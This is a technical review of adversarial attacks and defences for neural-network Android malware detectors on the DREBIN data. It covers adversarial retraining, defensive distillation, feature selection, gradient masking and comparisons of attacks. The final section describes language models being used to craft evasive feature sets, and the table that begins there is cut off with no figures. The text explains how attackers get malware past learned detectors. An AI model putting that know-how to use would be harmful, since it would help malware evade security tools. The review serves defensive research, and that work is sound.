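$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

The six-point difference between 73% and 67% exceeds its 95% margin of error, which is 3.7 points with 1,200 apps and 1.8 points with 5,020. The one-point drop at a ratio of 0.5 is within both margins, so it is not evidence of an improvement, even if Grosse and colleagues attacked every malicious app that the network had detected. If they attacked the same apps both times, the margins would probably be narrower, because the two results for an app tend to agree.

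By contrast, similarity within malware families widens the margin of error, because closely related samples are likely to evade a network or fail together. If 1,200 related apps carried only as much information as 300 unrelated ones, the margin would grow to 7.3 points, and the six-point drop would fall within it. The figure of 300 is only an illustration, and calculating the real one would require results for each family.

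Differences between training runs, which the sampling formula leaves out, could matter more. Besides the mismatch at a ratio of 0.3, Grosse and colleagues give two sets of values for the undefended network with a ratio of 0.5. The main results list a misclassification rate of 69.35%, an average of 13.47 added features and 6.37% false negatives. For the baseline in their feature-selection experiment, they give 62%, around 15 features and 7% false negatives. The differences suggest that they trained more than one network with these settings. In describing that experiment, they also remark that misclassification rates varied strongly between similar models.

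If these pairs do come from separate training runs, networks with identical settings can differ by seven to ten points, which is as large as any drop from retraining for which the text gives numbers. This spread is not a direct estimate of the error in the retraining results, because a retrained network starts from the original's weights and so shares most of the random variation from the first training. The two networks differ because of the choice of attacked and benign apps in the batch and the randomness of dropout. One run per condition is not enough to show how much these matter. Grosse and colleagues could have found out with little computation by retraining the same network on ten different batches, since each retraining took only one pass over a few hundred apps.

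### Training and testing on the same malware

The 250 attacked samples in the largest batches correspond to 4.5% of the 5,560 malicious apps, and 100 samples to 1.8%. Each sample started as a malicious app from the collection. Grosse and colleagues used all the malware for the original training and describe no separate test set. They don't say whether the second test excluded the apps they had modified to make the attacked samples.

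If they kept these apps in the test set, some of the improvement might be limited to them. Stopping all 100 chosen apps from evading detection, with no change for the rest, would lower the misclassification rate by two points among 5,020 tested apps. Among 1,200, it would lower the rate by more than eight points, which is more than the whole reported drop. Retraining is unlikely to have stopped all 100, since the second attack could pick new features, but even a partial effect would exaggerate how well the defence works on malware the network has never seen. The effect could also extend to many more samples from the same families.

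*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), by the same five authors, used a stricter procedure. They rebuilt the DREBIN network with 955 features and set aside a random tenth of the apps for testing. They crafted attacked samples from the training apps and trained a new network on a mixture in which one third of the inputs were attacked. Then they ran new attacks, starting from the test apps. The new network had a third output class for attacked inputs, so its results do not show how well retraining with the label "malware" works. The paper does report the effect on accuracy for unaltered apps, which is missing from the retraining experiment. Accuracy on unaltered test apps fell by 0.2 points from 97.7%.

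### Why more samples might make things worse

According to the 2017 paper, the rise to 79% probably occurred because the network was trained on too many attacked samples and overfit to the particular way the attack changed them.

The first small network from the explanation of the attack shows how this could happen. Its malware score was

$$g = 0.4 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2-1.5a-0.4b) - 0.9c - 0.5d$$

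and the attack evaded it by adding *a* and *c*. Suppose that retraining on such samples reduces the weight on *c* from −0.9 to zero. The old attacked sample now has a score of 0.4, and the network correctly classifies it as malware. A new attack starts with *a* again, finds that *c* no longer has any effect, and adds *d*. The score drops to −0.1 and the app passes as benign. The retrained network withstands every copy of the old sample, but a fresh attack still succeeds with two added features.

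Retraining would soon remove this tiny network's weak points. A second round that removed the weight on *d* would leave the attack with only *a* and *b*, which can switch off the hidden unit but cannot bring the score below 0.4. The real network has some 233,700 manifest features. According to Grosse, the attack used 99 of them against the undefended network with a ratio of 0.3, 90 at 0.4 and 78 at 0.5. The figure of 89 in the 2017 paper is therefore the average of these three totals. One round of retraining exposes the network to about a hundred of the features that can be used against it, and may leave many substitutes.

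In this form, the explanation accounts for a defence that achieves nothing, but not for one that makes the network easier to evade. Removing the effect of *c* creates no new way past the small network, so every set of additions that works after retraining also worked before. For the rate to rise above its starting point, retraining must have created new evasions or made existing ones easier for the attack to find.

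The benign apps in the batch could have had such an effect. Many of them contain the common features that the attack adds, such as the intent category DEFAULT. If the network starts to treat these features as signs of malware, it may have to give more weight to other features typical of benign apps to keep classifying those apps correctly. An attacker could then add those features instead. This is a guess, and testing it would require looking at how the weights changed.

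The number of samples is also a problem for the 2017 paper's explanation, which requires 250 samples of one kind to do more damage than 100. Overfitting usually gets worse when a network trains for longer on few examples, and lessens when it sees more examples. The larger batch could do more damage if it meant more weight updates, or if the software summed the gradients of all the apps. If the software averaged the gradients and made one update, 250 samples would move the weights about as far as 100 did, and in a less random direction.

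Grosse and colleagues give a different explanation for the network with a ratio of 0.5. They suggest that it already fitted its training malware very closely and so needed more attacked samples to generalise. That would explain why only the largest batch helped, but the improvement was a single point. Both explanations came after the results, and neither paper describes an experiment to test them.

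The papers report only how the retrained network did against new attacks. Testing it on the old attacked samples too would have been an easy, direct check for overfitting to the attack. If it caught nearly all of the old samples but missed new ones, and the new attack relied on different features, that would be good evidence of overfitting. If it caught few of the old samples as well, the brief retraining had not taught it much.

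### The limits that the authors acknowledged

Grosse and colleagues point out that they tried only one round of retraining. Ideally, they write, one would repeatedly attack the newest network and retrain it on the resulting samples. They also recommend looking into the approach of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attack the current model throughout training.

The 2017 paper also cautions that adversarial training helps only against the kinds of changes the network saw in training, and that an attacker who knows about the defence may be able to adapt to it. The experiment itself could not establish either limit. The second attack had access to the retrained weights but used the same search method as the first. An attacker who expected retraining could choose features from outside the usual hundred or search several combinations at once.

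This was an early attempt to apply a defence from images to apps. The experiment attacked the defended network afresh, a basic requirement that is easy to overlook. Grosse and colleagues reported the conditions in which the rate rose, and the 2017 paper calls hardening such a detector very difficult. Herzog and colleagues later tested a much more extensive form of the idea, retraining every month on recent apps.

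As a proof of concept, the 2016 experiment supports the modest claim that anyone who can run the attack can use it to produce labelled training samples, and that adding them takes little computation. It is less clear that these samples make the detector harder to evade. Only one reported drop in the evasion rate of more than one percentage point comes with figures, and it depends on a baseline that the rest of the record contradicts. Even in that case, the attack still got two thirds of the detected malware past the retrained network.

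## Defensive distillation and feature selection on the same networks

Grosse and colleagues tested two other defences on the networks with two layers of 200 units. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output of the first. Feature selection trains a network on only some of the DREBIN features. Distillation lowered the misclassification rate far more than retraining did, while feature selection mostly raised it.

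### How defensive distillation works

Engineers first used distillation to shrink neural networks, training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one so that the small one could run on a device such as a phone. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept both networks the same size and used distillation to defend against inputs altered by an attacker.

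Distillation adds one number to the softmax function, the temperature *T*, which divides the scores. For a malware detector with two scores, the formula becomes

$$F_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{e^{x_0/T}+e^{x_1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together. If an app's malicious score is 3 points above its benign score, the network gives it a 95% probability of being malware at *T* = 1, but only 57% at *T* = 10.

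The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a first network on the true labels at a high temperature.
2. Run the training data through this network at the same temperature and record its output probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the same temperature. To classify new inputs, set the temperature back to 1.

The high temperature also widens the gap between a network's scores. At *T* = 10, a network needs a gap of 30 to give a class 95% probability, compared with 3 at *T* = 1. Training rewards confident correct answers, so the first network learns gaps about ten times as large, and the second network copies them. The gaps stay large when the temperature returns to 1, so the second network gives almost every input a probability extremely close to 0 or 1.

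### The case for distillation

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would help a network generalise. The first network might give a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1. A second network trained on these probabilities learns that the two digits look alike, which should make it less likely to overfit individual training images. This argument is weaker for malware detection, because with two classes a soft label contains only the first network's confidence in its classification.

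Papernot and colleagues also expected distillation to shrink the gradients that attacks rely on. If the scores stay fixed, raising the temperature reduces every entry of the Jacobian, partly because differentiating the softmax produces a factor of 1/*T*. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis. But the scores do not stay fixed, and if they grow by a factor of *T*, so do their gradients, which cancels the 1/*T*. Papernot and colleagues also noted that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the first, so any benefit has to come from imperfect training.

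They ran the saliency attack on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, trying to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

| Temperature | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
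| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the method's success rate on digits from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

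Distillation at a temperature of 1 also uses soft labels, but it gave almost no protection. This comparison is not conclusive, because labels at that temperature are close to 0 and 1 and contain little extra information. Papernot and colleagues also trained a network on labels that they had softened by hand, giving the correct class 0.9 instead of 1, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection came from the information about similarities between classes. It could also have come from the large scores, which training did not encourage in either of these two networks.

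Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### Results on DREBIN

Grosse and colleagues distilled their networks at a temperature of 10. In the 2017 paper they explain that higher temperatures reduced accuracy, severely so above 25. At a malware ratio of 0.4, distillation reduced the misclassification rate from 64.01% for the undefended network to 38.5%. This drop of more than 25 points is about four times the largest drop from retraining that the papers quantify.

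Distillation worked about as well on DREBIN as on photographs at the same temperature, though it did much better on digits. At a temperature of 10, it cut the attack's success rate on photographs from 87.89% to 47.56%, a relative reduction of 46%. The relative reduction on DREBIN at a ratio of 0.4 was 40%. Grosse and colleagues considered the effect weaker than on images, where they cite a success rate of about 5% after distillation, but that figure comes from photographs at a temperature of 100.

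The distilled networks were worse at detecting unaltered malware. False negatives rose strongly at all three ratios, though the text gives no numbers. False positives rose from 4% to 6.4% at a ratio of 0.5 and stayed the same at 0.3. Accuracy was between 93% and 95%, lower than the 95.7% a detector would get by labeling every app benign.

### Malware that the distilled networks missed without an attack

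Extra false negatives can by themselves lower the misclassification rate, because the rate excludes malware that the network misses even before it is modified, and that malware is probably also the easiest to disguise.

The formula for the total share of missed malware shows how much this could matter. At a ratio of 0.4, the undefended network missed 67% in total. For the distilled network, the total is

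$$\mathrm{FNR} + (1-\mathrm{FNR})\times 0.385$$

If the false negative rate had stayed at 8.13%, the distilled network would have missed 43.5% in total, a large improvement. The total would be 51% with a false negative rate of 20%, and 57% with a rate of 30%. At 46%, the total would again be 67%, erasing the improvement.

The reported accuracy gives a rough idea of where the false negative rate was. Malware makes up 4.3% of the collection, so

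$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 0.043\times\mathrm{FNR} - 0.957\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

This equation reproduces the accuracy of all three undefended networks. If the distilled network with a ratio of 0.4 was 95% accurate, the top of the reported range, and its false positive rate was still 3.19%, it must have missed 45% of unaltered malware, almost enough to cancel the gain. If its accuracy was the same but its false positive rate had risen to 4%, it missed 27% of unaltered malware, and 55% in total with the attack included. At a lower accuracy, the false negative rate would be higher in both cases. The true result at this ratio could therefore range from a useful improvement to none.

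At a ratio of 0.3, the same calculation gives an implausible result. If the false positive rate stayed at 1.29% and accuracy was 95%, the distilled network would have missed 87% of unaltered malware. Grosse and colleagues describe it only as "a less good classifier", which is too mild for a miss rate that high. One of the published figures may be wrong, or they may have measured accuracy and false positives on different apps.

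### Why a distilled network can stop the attack without being robust

The part of the drop not caused by extra false negatives may not reflect robustness either, because the attack ranks features by the gradient of the benign probability *F*₀, and distillation can make that gradient extremely small.

As in the worked example of the attack, this gradient is *F*₀*F*₁ times the gradient of *x*₀ − *x*₁, the difference between the two scores (logits). The factor *F*₀*F*₁ is the same for every feature and depends only on the network's confidence. It is about 0.045 when the malicious and benign scores differ by 3, and about 10⁻¹³ when they differ by 30.

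If distillation only multiplied both logits by ten, every app and every altered version of it would keep its label. The gradient of the logit difference would be ten times larger for every feature, and the factor *F*₀*F*₁ would shrink by the same proportion for every feature, so the same feature would still have the largest gradient. With exact arithmetic, the attack would add the same features in the same order and succeed against the same apps.

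The 32-bit numbers common in neural network software cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and some processors round values below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero. The product *F*₀*F*₁ reaches these limits at gaps of about 103 and 87, respectively. A gap of 30 therefore does not round the product to zero. But an app that the undefended network classed as malware with 99.99% confidence has a gap of about 9, and multiplying that gap by ten could round its gradients to zero. The attack stops when no permitted feature has a positive gradient, so it would report failure for this app even if adding a few features would still get it past the network.

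This numerical underflow could explain some of the drop on DREBIN, but so could a real change in how the network responds to features. Rerunning the attack on the distilled network, with features ranked by the gradient of *x*₀ − *x*₁ instead of *F*₀, could help tell the two apart. In theory, this gives the same ranking without the tiny factor. A return to a misclassification rate of about 64% would mean the defence had only disrupted the attack's gradient calculation, while a rate still near 38.5% would rule out underflow as the cause. All of this is inferred from the formulas, since neither paper reports gradient sizes or an attack on the logits.

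Underflow is less likely given the procedure Grosse and colleagues describe. They write that they started from the original classifiers and computed their output at a high temperature. If they trained those classifiers at the ordinary temperature, the first network's scores were never inflated, and the scores of a second network that copied them would not have been either.

In that case, the second network may not have finished training. A new network might give every app a 50% probability of being malware. With an ordinary label, the error that drives the update of its malicious score is then 0.5. If the first network had a gap of 3, the soft label at a temperature of 10 is 57%, so the error is only 0.07. This error is also divided by the temperature, which makes the update about 67 times smaller than with an ordinary label. At a temperature of 25, it would be about 400 times smaller. If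 Grosse and colleagues kept the same learning rate and ten epochs, training might have ended well before the second network matched the first. This would explain both the lost accuracy and why higher temperatures made it worse. It would also mean that much of the lower misclassification rate came from a weaker detector.

The number of added features does not show clearly whether distillation made the network more robust. At a ratio of 0.4, the attack added an average of 14.84 features before distillation and 16 after. If every failed attempt used all 20 additions, the successful ones needed about 12 before distillation and only about 10 after, perhaps because the apps that still evaded the network were the easiest to disguise. But some failed attacks may have stopped early for lack of a positive gradient, which would have lowered the overall average.

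### How Carlini and Wagner broke distillation on images

A month after the first paper on DREBIN, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could adapt to distillation. They trained an ordinary network and a distilled one on handwritten digits, using the same nine-layer design as Papernot and colleagues and a temperature of 100. The networks were 99.4% and 99.1% accurate, respectively. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, about 80 times larger.

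Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency attack by dividing the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, which undoes the inflation caused by distillation. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The repaired attack made the network assign digits to the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% with the original attack on a distilled network.

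Against the ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change 45 pixels on average. By these numbers, the distilled network was easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. Their claim that distillation makes a network no more secure does not depend on the exact difference.

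They developed much stronger attacks in a longer paper. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the search for an attacked image as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term measures the size of the change δ. The function *f* compares the logit *Z* of the target class *t* with the highest of the other logits, and the constant *c* balances the two terms. With κ = 0, *f* reaches its minimum once the target class has the highest logit. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target class leads by that margin. Because the formula uses logits, the softmax cannot flatten the gradients.

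Carlini and Wagner built three versions of the attack, one each to limit the number of changed pixels, the overall Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on every distilled network tested, for both digits and photographs. The version that limits the number of changed pixels is the closest to adding features to an app. For a randomly chosen target class, it changed an average of 16 pixels per digit before distillation and 19 after. For photographs, the average rose from 13 to 15.

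Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly overstates one of their results, because the average Euclidean distance for photographs nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60. But the change is still small compared with the original claim that the attack almost never works.

They also trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old saliency attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The distance the new attack needed barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore kept the old attack from finding inputs that fooled the networks, even though those inputs were about as close as before.

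Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They generated adversarial images on an ordinary network, requiring misclassification by a wide margin κ, and tested them on the distilled one. With κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them. A margin of κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made this kind of transfer somewhat harder.

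Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### Gradient masking

The original data already contained signs of the problem. Papernot and colleagues had measured gradients on 10,000 photographs with 32-bit arithmetic. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for eight photographs without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around its inputs.

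Their confidence figures fit the other explanation. They averaged the network's confidence over all photographs, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06% at a temperature of 20. The network was right 81.39% of the time, so its confidence when it was right must have averaged about 99.6%. A network with nearly 100% confidence on almost all inputs has flat output probabilities, but a small change to the input can still switch it from one high-confidence answer to another.

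In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade their defence. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that an attack needs without reducing the network's errors. Adversarial inputs made for an undefended copy of the network often fool the distilled network too, which they recognised as a separate weakness.

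Papernot and McDaniel's revised method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network many times with dropout switched on and measures how much the scores vary. The second network learns to assign uncertain inputs to an additional "outlier" class. On digits, this lowered accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28% and caught many attacked images when the changes were small, but it worked less well as the changes grew. Attacks made on other networks succeeded about as often as direct attacks, which suggests that the method relied less on masking.

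The attack on DREBIN differentiates the softmax output, as Papernot and colleagues did when they attacked distilled image networks. The fix in Carlini and Wagner's short paper would carry over with a change to one line of code, because dividing both scores by ten works as well for binary features as for pixels. Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote the 2017 paper on DREBIN, which appeared a year after the fix but reports the 2016 distillation results without testing the fix.

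### Distillation for Windows malware

In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested distillation on a much larger collection of 2,373,671 Windows files. They recorded what each file did when an antivirus engine ran it in an emulator. They selected 50,000 yes-or-no features from text strings in memory and calls to system functions. They distilled networks with one to four hidden layers of 2,000 units, using temperatures of 2 and 10.

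The attacker knew the whole model and changed one feature per step, up to 20 in total. One attack removed features typical of malware, another added features typical of benign files, and a third alternated between the two. Each attack had one version that picked features by gradient and another that picked them at random from the same group.

Distillation made the attacks less successful, and the higher temperature helped more. Unlike on DREBIN, it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Stokes and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million files for up to 200 epochs, so their second networks had a much better chance to learn from weak soft labels. This fits the idea that the distilled DREBIN networks had not finished training, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

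At a temperature of 10, removing malicious features was the most effective attack, and adding benign ones was the least effective of the three gradient-based attacks. Results from an attack that only adds features, like the one on DREBIN, may therefore understate what an attacker can do to a distilled network. But removing features is harder in practice. Stokes and colleagues changed only the feature vectors and assumed that a malware author could rewrite the program to reach the same goal another way.

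They explained the benefit of distillation with the same 1/*T* argument as Papernot and colleagues, and they too chose features by the gradient of the output probabilities. They did not report an attack on the logits, so their results leave open the same question as those on DREBIN. They also tried weight decay, which penalises large weights and should also make a network smoother, but it left the network more vulnerable than no defence at all. If distillation worked by smoothing the network, weight decay should have helped at least a little, which suggests that distillation works in some other way. The most effective defence was a majority vote among three or five separately trained networks.

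### Training on fewer features

Grosse and colleagues also tried to make the network more robust by reducing the number of features. They hoped this would give the attacker fewer options and make the network less sensitive to changes.

The first feature selection experiments used simple rules. One rule kept only the features from the manifest, about 234,000 of the 545,333. The attack then succeeded against up to 99% of the detected malware, compared with about 62% for the regular network. This is probably because the rule discards API calls and other strings from the code, which are signs of malware that the attack cannot alter, since it adds features only to the manifest. The network is left with only manifest features, and the attacker can add more of these to offset the remaining signs of malware.

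The opposite rule, using only features from the code, would have reduced the misclassification rate to zero, because an attack limited to the manifest could not change the network's classification of any app. An attacker who added code could still evade the network. Grosse and colleagues did not test this rule, but it shows how much the rate depends on what the attacker may change.

Other rules removed the one or two largest feature classes, or kept only features that occur in more than a few apps. Requiring a feature to occur in more than one app left 177,438 features, so about two thirds of DREBIN features occur in only one app. This last rule lowered the misclassification rate by around 8 points in one case. Most of the other networks became easier to evade, and the few improvements did not hold across malware ratios.

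A more selective method ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another:

$$I=\sum_{x} p(x)\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here *x* records whether an app has the feature, *y* is the app's label, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that label given *x*. The value is zero if the feature is equally common in malware and benign apps, and it rises as the feature better predicts the label.

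Grosse and colleagues trained networks on the top 50 to 2,000 features, at a malware ratio of 0.5. Networks with fewer than 250 features were poor detectors. Those with 250 to about 1,600 missed around 7% of unaltered malware, like the regular network. The attack succeeded against them at least 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the regular network, and needed an average of 12.5 added features instead of 15. At 1,700 features the attack's success rate dipped to about 60%, but this may well be chance, because networks with nearly the same number of features had very different rates.

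They then reversed the ranking and trained on the least informative features, hoping that a network with many equally weak features would not depend on any one of them. These networks detected unaltered malware about as well as the regular network, but the attack enabled 82% of the malware to evade them on average. Even the most resistant one, which 70.1% of the malware evaded, was easier to evade than the regular network.

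Grosse and colleagues explained the failures by arguing that each feature has more influence when there are fewer of them. This fits the networks trained on the most informative features, where the attack needed fewer additions. It does not fully explain the results for the reversed ranking. Because so many features tie for the lowest values, the networks that used this ranking were trained on much larger feature sets, yet they were generally easier to evade.

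## Tests against attacks not used in training

Grosse and colleagues tested all their defences with saliency-guided feature addition, the same attack that generated the samples for retraining. A real attacker can use a different attack, which may search the same set of allowed changes in another way, for instance without gradients, or make changes that the training never covered, such as removing features. Even perfect min-max training gives no guarantee against changes outside the set it covers.

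### Twelve attacks and four defences

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 to 300 units on two collections of apps. One was the DREBIN collection, reduced to the 500 features that best predicted the label in a chi-squared test. The other was a public set of 398 apps, half of them malicious, with 330 permission features. They kept a quarter of each collection for testing.

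Stokes and colleagues had run six of the twelve attacks on Windows malware. These six add features, remove them, or alternate between the two, with the features chosen by gradient or at random. Adding features by gradient is the same strategy as saliency-guided addition, so only eleven of the attacks are distinct.

Four more attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Two move the whole vector in several small steps and then round each value to 0 or 1, one by a fixed rule and the other by a random rule. Bit gradient ascent switches on every feature whose gradient is at least the root mean square of all the gradients, and bit coordinate ascent changes one feature per step. The last attack, MalGAN, trains a network to add features to malware, using feedback from a second network.

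Podschwadt and Takabi used the min-max approach for adversarial training, with gradient steps and fixed rounding as the inner search. They also tried distillation at a temperature of 10 and an ensemble of three differently shaped networks. The fourth defence, random feature nullification, sets randomly chosen features to zero during training and classification to make gradients harder to compute. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each network.

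| Attack | DREBIN, no defence | Permissions, no defence | Distillation | Nullification | Adversarial training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered malware) | 5.6 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 15.0 | 100 | 100 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 100 |
| Gradient steps, random rounding | 15.0 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 100 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 5.6 | 11.7 | 100 | 72.5 | 3.9 | 100 |
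| Bit coordinate ascent | 12.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 68.5 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| Saliency-guided addition | 32.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Addition by gradient | 32.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Random addition | 6.0 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| Removal by gradient | 25.4 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Random removal | 24.7 | 100 | 100 | 86.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Alternating, by gradient | 27.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 100 |
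| Alternating, random | 18.1 | 96.1 | 90.2 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 98.0 |
| MalGAN | 0.0 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

These rates appear to include malware that the network misses even without an attack, because attacks that have no effect have the same rate as unaltered malware. They are therefore closer in meaning to the total share of malware missed than to the misclassification rate in the 2016 experiments.

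### Which apps the defence results describe

Podschwadt and Takabi do not state which collection they used for the defence comparison, but it was almost certainly the 398 apps. The undefended rates in that comparison match the permission results in all 13 rows, including the 11.7% error on unaltered malware. The corresponding error on DREBIN was 5.6%.

The rates also suggest that the test set was a quarter of 398 apps, or about 100, half of them malicious. Excluding MalGAN and the unaltered malware, 22 of the 23 defence results below 100% are multiples of 1/51 after rounding. For example, the 27.5% for saliency-guided addition is 14 apps out of 51. The MalGAN rates are multiples of 1/48. A quarter of DREBIN would have contained about 1,390 malicious apps, and rates measured on that many would not be spaced so widely.

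The study seems to contain no figures for adversarial training on DREBIN. The permission set is an unusually easy target, because an attacker who can add permissions can influence every kind of feature the network uses. The 2016 network that used only manifest features had the same weakness.

Podschwadt and Takabi report one defence result for DREBIN. Distilling the 500-feature network gave a false positive rate of 1.0, meaning the network flagged every benign app. They suggest feature selection or class imbalance as the cause, and say the result made evasion attacks unnecessary. Both comments would fit better if the network had labelled every app benign, so they may have meant the false negative rate, though the network was useless in either case.

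### How far the protection carried over

Adversarial training reduced evasion by the attack used in training from 100% to 7.8%, or 4 of the 51 malicious apps. It reduced evasion by saliency-guided addition from 100% to 27.5%. With only 51 apps, the 95% confidence interval for the 27.5% rate runs from about 17% to 41%. Much of the protection carried over to saliency-guided addition, but more than three times as many apps evaded the network as with the attack used in training.

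Removing malicious features still evaded the network every time. This is expected if the training samples contained only additions, as the requirement to preserve the malware's function suggests. More surprisingly, alternating between removing and adding features succeeded only 25.5% of the time. If both attacks had the same limit on changes, the alternating search missed about three quarters of the possible evasions, because removing features alone would have succeeded with every app.

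MalGAN's success rate fell from 77.1% to 62.5%, or from 37 to 30 of 48 apps. This drop is weak evidence of any protection, because it is under 15 points and the 95% margin of error for two independent samples of this size is about 18 points. On the undefended network, MalGAN changed an average of 164 of the 330 features. Its samples may therefore be quite unlike those used in training.

A low evasion rate in the table can also reflect a badly tuned attack. For malware, the usual loss is −log *F*₁, whose gradient with respect to a feature is ∂*F*₀/∂*X*ⱼ divided by *F*₁. Since *F*₁ is the same for every feature, bit coordinate ascent and saliency-guided addition should rank the absent features identically. Yet bit coordinate ascent evaded the undefended permission network only 13.7% of the time, while saliency-guided addition evaded it 100% of the time. Most likely the attacks used different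 settings, such as the number of steps. The 3.9% rate for bit coordinate ascent after adversarial training is therefore not evidence of strong protection.

Of the four defences, only adversarial training helped broadly, lowering the success rate of ten of the twelve attacks and raising none. Distillation and the ensemble each lowered the success rate of one attack and raised that of four. Random nullification lowered the success rate of six attacks, but the network then missed 85.6% of unaltered malware. Podschwadt and Takabi conclude that adversarial training helps against every attack within their threat model, but warn that it works best against attacks used in training.

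Adversarial training reduced the network's misses on unaltered malware from 11.7% to 2.7%. The paper's case would be stronger if it also reported the trained network's false positive rate, because the drop may only mean that the network flags more apps of every kind.

### A separate class for attacked inputs

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, by the same researchers as the DREBIN experiments, criticised adversarial training on these grounds two years earlier. It argues that adversarial training and distillation both "fail to adapt to changes in the attack strategy" and so create an arms race. It proposes giving the network an extra output class for attacked inputs instead.

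On DREBIN, training with the extra class did not make the network more robust to the saliency attack, but it raised the average number of features the attack changed from 2.3 to 5.8. The researchers allowed the attack to change any of the 955 features they had kept, not just those from the manifest. Before this training, the attack succeeded 99.991% of the time. A single failure among the 556 or so malicious test apps would have lowered the rate to 99.8%, so the figure probably also counts benign apps that the attack made look malicious.

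They then repeated the experiment with a deliberately weaker version of the attack, which needed 6.6 changes to evade the network before adversarial training. After they trained a network on this version's samples, it failed even with 90 changes. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made the defence look perfect. They do not report how well the stronger attack worked against this second network.

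The defended network misclassified only 0.8% of the samples crafted on the original, undefended network, but 35.8% of those crafted on another network with the same defence. Attacks on the defended network itself still succeeded about as often as before adversarial training.

The researchers trained on one attack and tested with another only for handwritten digits. A network trained on saliency samples handled the fast gradient sign method fairly well, with an error rate of 20.8% for the smallest changes and 0.3% for the largest. But a network trained on fast gradient samples had an error rate of 90.4% under the saliency attack, so the new class, like the defences it was meant to improve on, could fail against an attack not used in training.

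Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, soon broke the method on digits. They trained the extra class on samples from their own optimisation attack, and the network recognised 98.5% of new samples made for an undefended network. The same attack run directly on the defended network succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only 10% larger than for the undefended one. An attacker without access to the defended network could train a similar one on other data and use samples made against it, which worked 98% of the time. Grosse and her co-authors acknowledged this result in a footnote.

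### Training on samples from language models

More recent attacks on DREBIN features do not need gradients. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used pairs of large language models. The first model adds one feature to an app's feature list. The second judges whether the app is malicious and explains why, and the first uses this explanation to choose another feature to add or to replace the last one. They allowed up to ten attempts per app. The attack uses the malware detector only after the second model has classified the app as benign.

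They tested this attack, LAMLAD, on detectors trained on 80% of a balanced collection of 40,000 apps. Each model in a pair was either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave four pairings. For the defence, they took 50 successful samples from each pairing, labelled all 200 as malware and retrained the detectors on these and the original data.

| Detector | Success before, by pairing | Average before | Reported fall | Average after (calculated) |
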